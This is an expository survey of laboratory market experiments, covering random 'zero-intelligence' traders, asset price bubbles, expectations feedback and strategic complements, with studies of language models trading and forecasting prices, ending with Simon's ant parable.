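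However, the human prices did not reach the equilibrium price shown in the first column. In the second row, they settled about 16 above it. Brewer and colleagues attribute this to the speed at which offers circulated. Someone who receives a very profitable offer uses it quickly, and it soon reaches the next person, while an unprofitable one sits on a screen for two minutes, so profitable offers appear more often over an hour. When the experimenters counted each offer as many times as it had appeared, the recalculated supply and demand curves crossed near the prices people had settled on.

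The recalculated equilibrium fits well, but the experimenters could calculate it only afterwards, from the trading it was meant to explain. It also came close to the random traders' average prices. For the first schedule, for example, it was 80 for the random traders, whose trades averaged 78.3. So the flow of offers seems to account for roughly where prices lie, even without intelligent traders. People agreed more closely on a price. Late in the first schedule, a typical trade between people was within 3 of the average, while one between random traders was off by 26.

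Brewer and colleagues leave open which human ability produces this agreement. Memory of recent prices is an obvious candidate because ZIP and belief-learning traders use it successfully, but the students could also reason about other people's motives. The experiment shows only that people don't need the narrowing.

### Random orders on real exchanges

Models of random traders can still predict some features of real prices. Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2005), in *The predictive power of zero intelligence in financial markets*, modelled the London Stock Exchange without giving traders any values or costs. Some orders name a price and wait, others trade immediately at the best price available, and waiting orders are cancelled at random. Immediate orders use up the waiting orders closest to the current price, which widens the spread between the best bid and the best ask. New waiting orders narrow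 it again.

The model predicts the spread from the rates at which these events occur. Across 11 stocks, it accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in the average spread and 76 per cent of the variation in how quickly prices wander, with only one free parameter. The sample is small, though, and the model takes the order rates as given. The researchers measured those rates on the exchange itself, where they depend on decisions by real traders, who may cancel orders when news arrives or place more when the spread is wide. The model also can't be used to judge whether a share price is right, because it doesn't include what the share is worth.

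Farmer and the economist John Geanakoplos later wrote in *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics* (2008) that such models are sometimes highly unrealistic. Researchers have since replaced models of purely random orders with "low intelligence" models, which more closely reproduce how real traders place and cancel orders.

In Othman's model of prediction markets, random traders price unlikely events above their average estimate. A share pays one dollar if some event happens, so a trader who considers the event 30 per cent likely values the share at 30 cents. Each trader bids a random price below their own estimate or asks a random price above it. If the estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 50 per cent, their average is 25 per cent, but by Othman's formula the average trade is at about 29 cents. Data from real prediction markets show the same tendency to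 overprice unlikely events. Othman argues from this similarity that such markets don't need a few expert traders to set their prices. The similarity is weak evidence, however, because models with rational traders who tolerate risk produce the same bias.

### When simple traders make more money

Contests between trading programs measure which one earns the most, not whether prices converge. In the early 1990s, the Santa Fe Institute ran double auctions among more than 30 programs for prizes totalling $10,000. Todd Kaplan's winning program waited until the best bid and ask were close together, a price looked good compared with the previous period, or time was running out, and then took the deal if it was profitable enough. It beat programs that forecast prices or learned. Cliff points out that it relied on other programs to do the bargaining and did poorly against copies of itself.

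Adaptive programs then did well for some years. In 2001, researchers at IBM had people trade against ZIP and an improved version of Gjerstad and Dickhaut's belief-learning traders. ZIP traders earned 103 per cent of what they would have made at equilibrium prices, the belief-learning traders 102 per cent and the people 88 per cent. These averages come from only six sessions. In 2006 Perukrishnen Vytelingum introduced the Adaptive-Aggressive trader, which estimates the equilibrium price from recent trades. It became widely regarded as the best published program.

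That reputation rested on fewer than 30,000 simulated markets. In *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate*, Snashall and Cliff (2019) ran more than a million, with every possible mixture of the competing programs, and an older IBM program called GDX regularly did better than the Adaptive-Aggressive trader. Cliff had earlier run over 3.4 million sessions with changing market conditions for *Exhaustive Testing of Trader-agents in Realistically Dynamic Continuous Double Auction Markets*. In those sessions, the Adaptive-Aggressive trader lost overall to both ZIP and Shaver, a program that just improves on the best quote by one cent whenever it can do so without risking a loss. In 2020, Cliff and Michael Rollins again found that very simple traders beat adaptive ones.

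Shaver has no memory, but unlike a random trader, it reads the best current price and improves on it. Other traders may have worked out that price by learning, so Shaver's profits are little evidence of how a market made up only of Shavers would behave. The results also depend on the mix of traders, so there may be no trader that is best against every set of competitors.

Wright and Wellman, in *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, asked whether random trading would survive if a trader could learn to do better. They first found mixtures of random strategies from which no trader would gain by switching to another random strategy in the set. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that make money, to search a much larger range of strategies. The program found more profitable strategies that took account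 of the current quotes and the chance of a trade. These earned only slightly more than well-tuned random strategies, so a trader in such a market has only a weak reason to learn.

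## Price bubbles in experimental asset markets

In most of the markets described so far, buyers consumed a unit or redeemed it with the experimenter rather than reselling it. Buyers of shares can resell them, so what they should pay today depends partly on what others will pay later. Random traders cannot take future prices into account, and this matters even with only one extra trading season.

In 1977 Ross Miller, Charles Plott and Vernon Smith ran a market with two seasons. Demand was higher in the second, but buyers could buy a unit in the first season and keep it for the second. If nobody did, the equilibrium prices would be $1.40 and then $2.00. If buyers carried over four units, a single price of $1.70 would clear both seasons, with seven sales in each. One group of students reached 92.6 per cent efficiency the first time they played the two seasons, and at least 95 per cent in each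 of the next four attempts.

Miller (2002), in *Don't Let Your Robots Grow Up To Be Traders*, put random traders who obeyed the no-loss rule into the same market. Buyers bought for their most valuable use first, which for all of them was in the second season. In 720 of 2,000 runs, nine units sold in the first season and three in the second. Prices in those runs averaged slightly above $2.00 in the first season and fell to $1.34 at the start of the second. At least two of the nine early units cost their sellers $1.85 or more, while at least four units that would have cost $1.70 or less went unsold in the second season. Average efficiency over all runs was 87.7 per cent. No trade made a loss, but an efficient outcome required some buyers to wait in the first season because they expected a lower price in the second.

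### A share with a known value

Smith, Suchanek and Williams (1988), in *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets*, extended trading to 15 or 30 periods and replaced the good with a share that pays dividends. Duffy and Ünver (2003), in *Asset Price Bubbles and Crashes with Near-Zero-Intelligence Traders*, describe one of the designs. Three of its nine traders start with three shares and $2.25, three with two shares and $5.85, and three with one share and $9.45. They trade in a double auction for four minutes per period. Anyone with enough cash can buy, and anyone with a share can sell. After each period, every share pays its holder a random dividend that averages 12 cents. After the fifteenth period, the experimenter buys back all the shares for $1.80 each.

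The fundamental value of a share is the expected sum of the payments it has still to make. In period *t* it is

*V*ₜ = 0.12 × (16 − *t*) + 1.80,

which falls from $3.60 in the first period to $1.92 in the last. (Another common version has an expected dividend of 24 cents and no buy-back, so the value falls from $3.60 to 24 cents.) The traders did not even have to work this out, because their screens displayed it in every period.

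A share pays the same to whoever holds it, so trading it creates no surplus unless traders differ in their attitude to risk. Allocative efficiency, the measure on which random traders did so well, therefore cannot be used to tell a good market from a bad one here. The price can still be wrong. Someone who pays $5.00 for a share in period 8, when it is worth $2.76, and keeps it to the end can expect to lose $2.24 to the seller.

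If all traders were rational and cared only about expected earnings, they would either not trade or trade at the fundamental value. Instead, 14 of the 22 experiments produced a bubble followed by a crash. Prices typically started below the fundamental value, rose well above it, stayed high while that value fell, and dropped sharply near the end. In the nine-trader design, the average share changed hands seven times.

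Researchers often measure the size of a bubble by its price amplitude. They express each period's gap between price and fundamental value as a share of that value, then subtract the smallest figure from the largest. A market that follows the fundamental value has an amplitude of zero. One that starts 70 per cent below it and peaks at 68 per cent above it has an amplitude of 1.38, which was the average in the nine-trader sessions. The design became so common that *A Review of Research into Smith, Suchanek and Williams Markets* drew on 33 published articles, 25 working papers and nearly 1,600 measurements of bubbles.

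### The search for a cause

Bubbles can form even when buyers cannot resell their shares, so the hope of reselling at a higher price does not explain every bubble. In 2001 Vivian Lei, Charles Noussair and Charles Plott ran a market in which four people could only buy and four could only sell, over 12 periods, with an average dividend of 10 cents and no buy-back. In the first period a share was worth $1.20 and could not pay more than $1.60, so anyone who paid more than $1.60 was certain to lose money. Two of the three sessions still had a bubble and a crash, and according to Duffy and Ünver, 39 per cent of trades took place above the most that the share could still pay. These buyers broke the no-loss rule, although they needed only one multiplication to follow it.

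Bubbles can therefore form without resale, though Lei and colleagues did not conclude that people never speculate. They suspected that some participants traded because they had little else to do in the experiment. Bubbles were rarer when participants could not resell the asset but could trade an ordinary good in a second market at the same time.

Another possibility is that people do not grasp that the value falls, since few real shares lose value on a timetable. In a 2001 experiment, Noussair, Stéphane Robin and Bernard Ruffieux kept the value constant, and bubbles still appeared in four of eight sessions. Michael Kirchler, Jürgen Huber and Thomas Stöckl (2012) varied the path of the value separately from the amount of cash in the market. Prices strayed furthest from the value when it was falling, and they were mostly too high when cash was also growing relative to the value of the shares.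 Both happen in the 1988 design, because dividends add cash while shares lose value. In its nine-trader version, the traders' cash is worth 0.8 times their shares at the start and about 2.4 times their shares at the beginning of the last period.

Kirchler and colleagues found that many participants expected the asset's fundamental value to stay constant. When the experimenters described the asset as shares in a gold mine that was running out, prices came much closer to the fundamental value. The payments and rules were the same, so the improvement must have come from traders understanding the asset better.

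Experience also reduces bubbles, though not in every setting. Porter and Smith, in *Stock Market Bubbles in the Laboratory*, concluded from the early experiments that only experience shared by the whole group brought trading at fundamental value. Martin Dufwenberg, Tobias Lindqvist and Evan Moore (2005) found that not everyone needs the experience. They had groups of six trade in the market three times, then replaced two or four members with newcomers. Bubbles remained small or absent, even when only a third of the traders were experienced.

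Reshmaan Hussam, David Porter and Vernon Smith (2008) trained groups of traders until their prices followed the shares' value. When they then added cash and made dividends more uncertain, bubbles returned. Anita Kopányi-Peuker and Matthias Weber (2021) ran each of their markets three times with the same people and saw large bubbles every time. Experienced traders thus seem to have learned how one particular market behaves rather than what a share is worth.

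Professional experience reduces bubbles but does not eliminate them. Utz Weitzel and colleagues (2020) ran 116 markets with 412 finance professionals and 502 students. The professionals also produced bubbles when the market started with a lot of cash or received more during trading, but their prices were closer to the fundamental value than the students'. Adding professionals to a student market made its prices more stable.

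### Random traders that remember one price

These experiments all varied what people knew or could do, whereas Duffy and Ünver looked for the simplest program that would produce a bubble. They could not use ZI-C traders, which never trade at a loss. Everyone puts the same value on a share, so if buyers never bid above it and sellers never asked below it, every trade would take place at exactly the fundamental value. Duffy and Ünver's traders can therefore trade at a loss, but they cannot bid more cash than they have or sell shares they do not own.

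Each trader gets five turns per period. On each turn, chance decides whether the trader bids or asks. The probability of a bid falls steadily from 48 per cent in the first period to 25 per cent in the last, as a crude substitute for knowing that the market will end. The price of the quote is

0.848 × *p* + 0.152 × *u*,

where *p* is the average price in the previous period and *u* is a random number between zero and 4.08 times the current fundamental value. Before the first period, *p* is zero. Duffy and Ünver call these traders "near-zero-intelligence" because they remember one number, but the pull of that number is strong.

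In the first period, *u* averages about $7.35, so the average quote is 0.152 × 7.35 = $1.12, far below the fundamental value of $3.60. In the second period, it is 0.848 × 1.12 + 0.152 × 7.11 = $2.03. If bids and asks stayed equally common and nobody ran short of cash, the average price would pass the fundamental value in the fourth period and peak at about $4.81 in the eleventh, when a share is worth $2.40. In the simulations, the growing share of sellers keeps prices lower, and the gap between price and value peaks at about $1.30. The price rises because it starts from zero and keeps moving towards the average of *u*, which is about twice the fundamental value, even though none of the traders expects it to rise. Later it falls because the value falls and buyers become scarce.

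The table compares these traders with people in four kinds of market. Turnover is the number of trades as a percentage of the number of shares.

| Market | Turnover, random traders | Turnover, people | Amplitude, random traders | Amplitude, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 design | 685% | 703% | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| One payment at the end | 741% | 559% | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| Constant value | 142% | 419% | 1.07 | 0.52 |
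| No resale | 92% | 82% | 3.63 | 3.48 |

The close match in the first row is expected, because Duffy and Ünver chose the model's four settings to fit the average prices and volumes of the human sessions. They kept the same settings for the next two markets, so those markets are a stricter test. The bubbles shrank, as they had with people, but were still one and a half to two times as large as the human ones. With a constant value, 95 of 100 simulated markets had a bubble, compared with half of the human markets. For the market without resale, Duffy and Ünver chose new settings and removed the simulated traders' falling tendency to buy. Prices then fell because buyers ran out of money. Even so, 79 per cent of the simulated trades took place at prices above the most that a share could still pay, twice the human figure.

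The upper limit on *u* also partly determines the height of the bubble, much as the permitted price range determined the average price of random traders in goods markets. If *u* could be at most twice the fundamental value, prices would move towards that value and not overshoot it by much. Duffy and Ünver set the limit at 4.08 times the fundamental value because this fitted the human data, so the model explains the shape of a bubble better than its size.

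The model also reproduces a finding it was not fitted to. In two of the three human sessions with the nine-trader design, prices tended to rise after periods in which bids outnumbered asks, by 3 to 4 cents for each extra bid. The figure for the random traders is 3.3 cents. This relationship could arise without eager buyers pushing up the price, because in the model bids become rarer over the session while prices stop rising. When Duffy and Ünver simulated a market with no fixed end, in which the tendency to buy does not fall, the relationship disappeared.

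### Why mindless traders fit failure as well as success

Simple random programs thus come close to matching the results of inexperienced people both in goods markets that work and in asset markets that do not. The results differ between the two kinds of market mainly because only the goods markets tie traders' quotes to value. In Gode and Sunder's auctions, the no-loss rule gave each trader a limit that did not depend on other people, and the auction produced an efficient outcome from those limits. A share that can be resold has no such limit, because paying more than its fundamental value can be profitable if somebody else will pay even more. Following the no-loss rule would therefore require a forecast of the resale price. Without personal limits, nothing keeps the price near the fundamental value, and the auction matches bids and asks as readily at $5 as at $2.

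This does not mean that people in bubbles are mindless, because speculators could produce the same average prices as random traders attached to the last price. Repeating the market would distinguish the two. The random traders remember only the previous period's price, so they would produce the same bubble each time, whereas people in the 1988 design learn to avoid it. Duffy and Ünver acknowledge that their model cannot explain this learning and offer the model only as an account of inexperienced traders.

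In their simulations without a fixed end, the market continues after each period with a probability of 90 per cent, so the fundamental value stays constant. Prices climb to about twice that value and never crash, which is another prediction that experimenters could test. Colin Camerer and Keith Weigelt had run somewhat similar markets with people in 1993. In some sessions prices slowly approached the fundamental value, and in others they stayed above or below it for a long time, so the model describes only some of these markets.

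### Language models trading shares

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) replaced the human traders with language models. Twenty copies of a model each started with four shares and 100 units of cash. In every period a share paid 0.4 or 1 unit with equal probability, cash earned 5 per cent interest, and after 30 periods the experimenters redeemed the shares for 14 units each. The fundamental value was 14 throughout, because the average dividend of 0.7 is 5 per cent of 14. The market was a call market, in which traders submit their orders at the same time and the computer sets one price for all trades.

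Henning and colleagues ran three markets with each of six language models from 2024 or earlier, and 19 markets with people for comparison. The typical distance between price and value, taken as the square root of the mean squared distance they report, was 0.7 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.9 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 4.2 for xAI's Grok-2 and 5.1 for OpenAI's older GPT-3.5. For the average human price it was 21, one and a half times the value of the share. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro traded well below the value before correcting upwards, which none of the human groups did to the same extent. Henning and colleagues concluded that language models price assets more rationally than people do and should not stand in for them in experiments.

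That conclusion depended on the choice of models. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) tested 14 models in a 20-period version of the market. With DeepSeek V3, the market almost never left a price of 14. Prices were typically 10.7 away from that level with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and 10.3 away with GPT-4o Mini, but only 0.2 away with Llama 3.3 70B, a later version of Meta's model. The rules, dividends and starting portfolios were the same in all these markets, so the differences came from the traders. In Gode and Sunder's auctions, by contrast, replacing students with ZI-C traders hardly changed efficiency.

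Ouyang and Sui also shrank the bubbles by adding prompt text that discouraged common investor errors, and enlarged them by adding text that encouraged those errors. In the gold mine experiment, too, a few words changed prices while the market stayed the same.

Most of what Ouyang and Sui learned about the cause of the bubbles comes from the price forecasts the models had to make before trading. After a price rise of 10 per cent, the models' forecasts for ten periods ahead were about 6 percentage points higher, although the fundamental value never changed. The models then traded on their forecasts much more consistently than human investors usually do. Ouyang and Sui also found that prices rose after periods in which bids exceeded asks, and took this as further evidence that optimistic forecasts reinforce themselves. This evidence is weak because Duffy and Ünver's random traders produce the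 same pattern without forecasting anything.

### Bubbles made of forecasts

In a design that Cars Hommes and colleagues published in 2008, participants only forecast prices and a formula does the trading. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, repeated it with 15 language models. A share pays 3 units per period and the interest rate is 5 per cent, so its fundamental value is 3/0.05 = 60. Six forecasters predict the next period's price, and the current price is

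(average forecast + 3) / 1.05.

The price is 60 if everyone forecasts 60 and 193 if everyone forecasts 200, so high forecasts largely produce high prices. The forecasters do not know the formula. They earn more the closer their forecasts are to the price, and nothing if they miss it by more than 7. A market runs for 50 periods, and no forecast may exceed 1,000.

The table shows some of the results for markets made up of one model, along with Hommes's six human groups. Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods in a row.

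| Forecasters | Average overpricing | Average peak price | Markets with a bubble |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 617% | 913 | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | 325% | 919 | 100% |
| People | 240% | 790 | 83% |
| Qwen3-32B | 212% | 428 | 40% |
| o3 | 142% | 810 | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 26% | 95 | 0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 1% | 61 | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0% | 60 | 0% |

The range is again very wide under a single set of rules. A fixed tendency in each model does not explain it, since GPT-4o Mini produced some of the worst mispricing in Ouyang and Sui's call market but no bubbles here.

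Random traders can produce a bubble without any skill, but Alibaba's Qwen3-14B apparently needed some skill to do so. When Saxena and colleagues switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning and changed nothing else, the bubbles disappeared. The researchers suggest that a model must be capable enough to extrapolate an accelerating trend but not so capable that it works out the fundamental value. OpenAI's o3 doesn't fit this explanation well, because it is a strong model and formed a bubble every time.

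The experiment was probably in some models' training data. When asked, o3, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash could identify it, and Gemini-3-Flash sometimes referred to the price formula, which nobody had given it. Knowing the formula may have helped it settle on 60, although 60 is also easy to calculate by dividing 3 by 0.05. The models that recognised the experiment did not all produce the same result, and o3 still formed bubbles.

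Saxena and colleagues then put six models in one market and ran it 50 times. Only two of the six formed bubbles on their own, yet 52 per cent of the mixed markets had one. In 12 per cent, prices were fairly calm in the first half and swung widely in the second. Henning and colleagues had earlier found a bubble in one of three mixed markets.

The reason is that the better forecasters did not keep forecasting 60. In markets with five copies of Qwen3-14B, a single Gemini-3-Flash began by forecasting the fundamental value, earned less than it could have, and switched to predicting what the others would forecast. It then earned more than they did, on average 536 points per period against 388. GPT-5 Mini switched more gradually, blending the fundamental value with the trend for a while, and earned 320 points against the others' 406. Its gradual switch slowed the bubbles, while Gemini-3-Flash made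 them steeper. After a peak, prices took 8.6 periods to halve in markets with only Qwen3-14B and 5.9 periods with Gemini-3-Flash present. A forecaster who knows the fundamental value thus has little reason to forecast it when the others ignore it, because forecasters are rewarded for predicting the next price.

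## When individual forecasting errors cancel and when they compound

In the forecasting markets that Saxena and colleagues filled with language models, high forecasts led to high prices, so a mistaken forecast that the models shared largely came true. In a crop market, the same mistake can have the opposite effect, because farmers who expect a high price plant more and the larger harvest lowers the price. Economists call it positive feedback when higher forecasts raise the price and negative feedback when they lower it.

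Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009), in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*, compared the two kinds of market in the laboratory. Their 78 participants, mostly students in Amsterdam, formed thirteen groups of six. In each of 50 periods everyone forecast the price, and a formula turned the average forecast *f* into the actual price:

- negative feedback (six groups): 60 − (20/21) × (*f* − 60)
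- positive feedback (seven groups): 60 + (20/21) × (*f* − 60)

The computer added a small random amount to each price, typically about half a unit. Participants in the negative-feedback markets advised importers, who supply more when they expect a high price, while those in the positive-feedback markets advised traders, who buy more when they expect one. The instructions explained this in words but didn't give the formulas. Participants saw past prices and their own forecasts, but not the forecasts of others. Only the sign in the formula differed between the two kinds of market. The researchers' earlier experiments had also varied how far ahead people had to forecast, as they explain in *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (2004).

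In both markets, 60 is the only forecast that comes true if everybody makes it. Suppose the average forecast is 70 instead. The price is then about 50.5 with negative feedback and about 69.5 with positive feedback. A perfect forecast earned 1,300 points, and a forecast that missed by 7 or more earned nothing. Someone who forecast 70 would earn nothing in the negative-feedback market and 1,294 points in the positive-feedback market.

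### Quick agreement on the wrong price

With negative feedback, prices swung widely for a few periods, then settled close to 60 before the tenth period in most groups. An occasional typing error or wild guess by one participant moved the price only briefly. With positive feedback, most groups' prices drifted slowly above and below 60, and in two groups they seemed to hover above 60. Heemeijer and colleagues report that average prices differed significantly from the rational prediction in all seven positive-feedback markets and in none of the negative-feedback ones.

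Participants agreed with each other sooner in the positive-feedback markets, where the price was wrong. Most came within 5 per cent of the actual price by period 4, compared with period 8 in the negative-feedback markets. Hommes (2013), in *Market Psychology, Animal Spirits and Reflexivity*, shows one group that agreed on a price of around 30 within two or three periods. Such groups had little reason to notice anything wrong, because participants in both kinds of market earned close to the maximum, and four of the seven positive-feedback groups earned more than the negative-feedback groups did.

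The markets diverged because people reacted to their errors, and the type of feedback determined which reactions were rewarded. The formulas alone do not produce this difference. If everyone repeated the last price, the gap between the price and 60 would halve about every 14 periods in both kinds of market. The price would jump from one side of 60 to the other with negative feedback and move gradually towards it with positive feedback. Forecasters who picked numbers at random between 0 and 100 would do equally badly in both and never improve, with an average price of 69.5 under negative feedback and 50.5 under positive feedback.

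Following a trend is one such reaction. If the price has risen from 50 to 52, a trend follower forecasts 54. If everyone forecasts 54, the next price is 54.3 with positive feedback and 65.7 with negative feedback. If everyone kept following the trend, a positive-feedback price would swing around 60 in cycles of about 29 periods, while a negative-feedback price's distance from 60 would soon more than double each period. People had to give up the method in the negative-feedback markets but could keep using it and earn well in the positive-feedback ones.

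Hommes describes a model in which forecasters switch between four simple rules according to how well each has recently done. They come to favor trend-following rules when feedback is positive, and a cautious rule that partly adjusts to the last price when feedback is negative. The simulated prices closely match those produced by people, but this is less surprising because the four rules resemble ones that researchers had estimated from people's forecasts.

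### Substitutes and complements

Economists have long argued that individual errors hardly matter because they cancel. If six people each miss by 10 in random directions, their average typically misses by only about 4. John Muth, who introduced the theory of rational expectations in 1961, added that the argument fails if the errors are strongly correlated. The participants in Amsterdam all looked at the same price history, so their errors were often strongly correlated. A shared error can still shrink if people who notice it profit by trading against it.

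Whether they gain depends on how one person's action affects the incentives of others. Actions are strategic substitutes if an increase by one person gives others a reason to reduce theirs, and strategic complements if it gives them a reason to increase theirs. Haltiwanger and Waldman (1985), in *Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality*, used this distinction to analyse populations in which only some people are rational. The rational people offset the errors of the rest when actions are substitutes, but partly imitate those errors when actions are complements, so a few naive people can then shift the aggregate outcome.

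The two price formulas show how large the effect is. Suppose some of the six forecasters always say 70, and the others know this and forecast the resulting price exactly.

| Forecasters who always say 70 | Price with negative feedback | Price with positive feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50.5 | 69.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 69.4 |
| 3 | 56.8 | 69.1 |
| 1 | 59.1 | 67.7 |

With positive feedback, one stubborn forecaster keeps the price almost 8 above 60, even though the other five make no errors. Their accuracy keeps the price high, because the best forecast is close to what the others forecast. With negative feedback, three accurate forecasters remove about two thirds of the error.

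Fehr and Tyran (2005), in *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes*, review experiments in which people set prices instead of forecasting them. In one, players in groups of four each chose a price between 1 and 30, and each player's best price was generally higher when the other three charged more. Halfway through, the experimenters cut the money supply by two thirds, which lowered the average equilibrium price from 18 to 6. Everyone received new payoff tables and could have moved to the new equilibrium at once.

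Groups whose tables showed real payoffs adjusted fairly quickly. Other groups saw the same payoffs multiplied by the average price, which made high prices look more profitable than they were. Their prices took a long time to fall, and players lost roughly half their income while prices were out of equilibrium. But when each person played against three computers programmed to respond optimally, prices fell quickly with either table. It seems that few people were confused themselves, but many expected others to be. That was enough reason to keep their own prices high, because with strategic complements a player's best price rises with the prices others set.

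In a later experiment, Fehr and Tyran kept the real payoffs the same and changed only whether a player's best price rose (complements) or fell (substitutes) as the others' average rose. If all four players expect last period's average price to continue, adjustment to the new equilibrium should take 12 periods in either version. If one of the four is instead fully rational, adjustment should take 11 periods with complements but only 2 with substitutes.

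People given the substitutes version did even better, with about 70 per cent jumping straight to the new equilibrium price. A rational player who expected the other three to be backward-looking would have gone past it to compensate, so most players evidently expected the others to adjust too. Roughly twice as many players immediately expected the new equilibrium as in the complements version. Fehr and Tyran suggest that people think harder when a wrong forecast costs more, as it does with substitutes. Hanaki and Takahashi (2024) likewise found that people extrapolated rising prices only when the game had strategic complements. How rationally people behave therefore depends partly on the environment, which makes it harder to credit an outcome to either rationality or the environment alone.

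Complements can also make a mistake permanent when a game has several equilibria. In another of Fehr and Tyran's games, groups that saw the misleading tables converged on an equilibrium with high prices and low real earnings. Some players tried for several periods to pull their group towards the better equilibrium by charging very little, but gave up because this was expensive as long as the others did not follow.

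### When a trading rule blocks the correction

A market's rules may prevent rational traders from opposing an error, even when they would gain by doing so. Ananda Ganguly, John Kagel and Donald Moser (2000) ran double auctions for an asset that paid either 500 or 50 francs. In one version, the chance of the high payment was 15 per cent, and traders then saw a forecast that was right 80 per cent of the time. After a favourable forecast, the correct probability of the high payment was 41 per cent, because so few assets paid well to begin with, and the asset was worth about 236 francs. Many traders ignored the low starting chance and took the probability to be 80 per cent, which made the asset seem worth 410.

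Prices stayed much closer to the mistaken value. Traders who knew better could sell the two units they owned, but the rules did not allow short selling, which means selling borrowed units. In another version, the starting chance was 85 per cent and the forecast was unfavourable, so the asset was worth about 314 francs, but traders who made the same mistake valued it at 140. Every trader had enough cash to buy all the units on the market, and prices came much closer to the correct value. The traders made the same kind of error in both versions, but they could correct a low price by buying, while correcting a high one required short selling.

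For a market to correct an error, someone in it must also see the error. Brian Kluger and Steve Wyatt built an asset market around the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle that most people get wrong. Prices were usually about right if at least two of the six traders understood the puzzle, but only a quarter of the groups had that many.

### Language models as forecasters

In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) repeated the Amsterdam experiment with six copies of a language model in place of six people. They used versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 available in early 2024 and kept the instructions close to the originals.

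With negative feedback, GPT-4's prices reached 60 in 10 to 15 periods, not much slower than people's. GPT-3.5's prices took about 25 periods and swung back and forth because the copies predicted that the next price would be close to the last. With positive feedback, GPT-3.5's prices had large, slow swings, while GPT-4's soon settled slightly above 60. Both models followed trends with positive feedback and mostly ignored them with negative feedback, as people did.

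The GPT-3.5 copies used more similar forecasting methods than people did, which may have slowed their convergence. Hommes attributes people's quick convergence under negative feedback partly to early disagreement, since high and low forecasts offset each other in the average. When all six copies make the same mistake, their errors don't offset each other, and the price moves to the opposite side of 60.

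Negative feedback did not correct every forecaster. The models saw the full history of prices and their own forecasts, but the researchers varied how many of its own earlier answers, including the reasoning, each model could see. GPT-4 converged when it could see three or five answers, but failed to converge in either kind of market when it could see only one. Seeing that a forecast was wrong helps only if the forecaster then changes its method, and GPT-4 apparently needed some record of its earlier reasoning to do that.

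One of GPT-3.5's bubbles also ended without any of the copies reasoning that prices were too high. Prices stopped rising when one copy lowered its forecast by 2.5, even though it wrote that it expected the upward trend to continue. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the lower forecast to the random variation they had allowed in the model's answers. The other copies gradually followed the price down. Greater ability has not reliably prevented bubbles, since some newer models also formed them in the markets of Saxena and colleagues.

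### Goods markets and asset markets

Heemeijer and colleagues believe that feedback explains much of the difference between laboratory markets for assets and those for goods, including the markets run by Smith and by Gode and Sunder. This is persuasive for assets that can be resold, since a trader who expects others to pay more has a reason to buy now. Fehr and Tyran mention Hoare's bank in London, which knew that shares were overvalued during the South Sea bubble of 1720. It bought them anyway and earned more in two years than in the previous twenty. But this kind of feedback cannot explain the bubbles that Lei, Noussair and Plott observed in markets where traders could not resell.

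The explanation fits Smith's auctions less well because it applies to goods that producers must start making before they know the price. Smith's sellers had fixed costs and produced nothing in advance. If anything, expectations in such an auction can be self-fulfilling for a while. Sellers who expect a high price ask for more, and buyers who expect one may agree to pay it, as long as it is below their value. ZI-C traders have no expectations, so neither kind of feedback can explain their high efficiency.

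The type of good doesn't determine which kind of feedback a market has, either. Heemeijer and colleagues attribute the price swings of some established commodities to speculators, who buy when they expect prices to rise. That is plausible, but it means one has to know who is trading, and why, before using the principle to predict anything about a market for wheat or copper.

The strength of the feedback matters as well as its sign. The fraction 20/21 is so close to 1 that a shared forecasting error moves the price almost all the way to the mistaken forecast. If the fraction were one half, an average forecast of 70 would produce a price of 65, and everyone who forecast 70 would see a clear error. Even if people only repeated the last price, the gap between the price and the fundamental value would halve every period. *Are Long-Horizon Expectations (De-)Stabilizing?*, by Evans, Hommes and colleagues,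 sets out a theory in which feedback is weaker when traders forecast further ahead, so asset prices should be more stable in markets where people plan for the long term.

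## Simon's ant: dividing the credit between agent and environment

In markets and elsewhere, it is hard to tell what an agent contributed and what its surroundings did. Herbert Simon, an economist, psychologist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, gave an example in *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of his book *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969, third edition 1996). An ant walking home across a beach goes around pebbles, climbs steep slopes at an angle and keeps changing direction. Drawn on paper, its path looks complicated enough to be that of an expert skier, or of a student searching for a proof in geometry. The path is complicated mainly because of the beach. Simon explained that the ant has a general sense of where home is but can't see far ahead, so it deals with each obstacle as it comes.

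Simon regarded this as an empirical hypothesis. To test it, a researcher gives a model ant a few simple rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle, and checks whether it behaves like real ants on this beach and similar ones. The comparison between beaches is important because a winding path alone proves little. An ant that turned at random after every step would leave one even on flat sand, but it wouldn't get home. After 1,000 steps it would typically be only about 32 steps from where it started. An ant with a sense of direction could have reached a nest almost 1,000 steps away, so its sense of direction explains why it arrives, while the beach explains its detours.

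Simon then made the same claim about people, but he limited it to thinking and counted most of what people remember as part of their environment. He counted memories this way because he wanted to find the few fixed properties of the mind, and what people remember is mostly learned. Vera and Simon explain in *Situated Action* that past environments influence behaviour through the information a system has stored.

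The second qualification is a large concession. In the market of six traders, those who remembered the going price of 6.50 achieved full efficiency, while those who only refused losses reached 80 per cent. We can say either that the traders' knowledge made the difference or that equally simple traders did better in a richer environment, depending only on whether we count memory as part of the trader or part of the environment.

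### Two blades

In 1990 Simon compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the structure of the task environment as one blade and the actor's computational capacities as the other. Todd and Gigerenzer (2003), in *Bounding rationality to the world*, conclude from this image that we can't judge whether a way of deciding is rational without examining the environment in which people use it.

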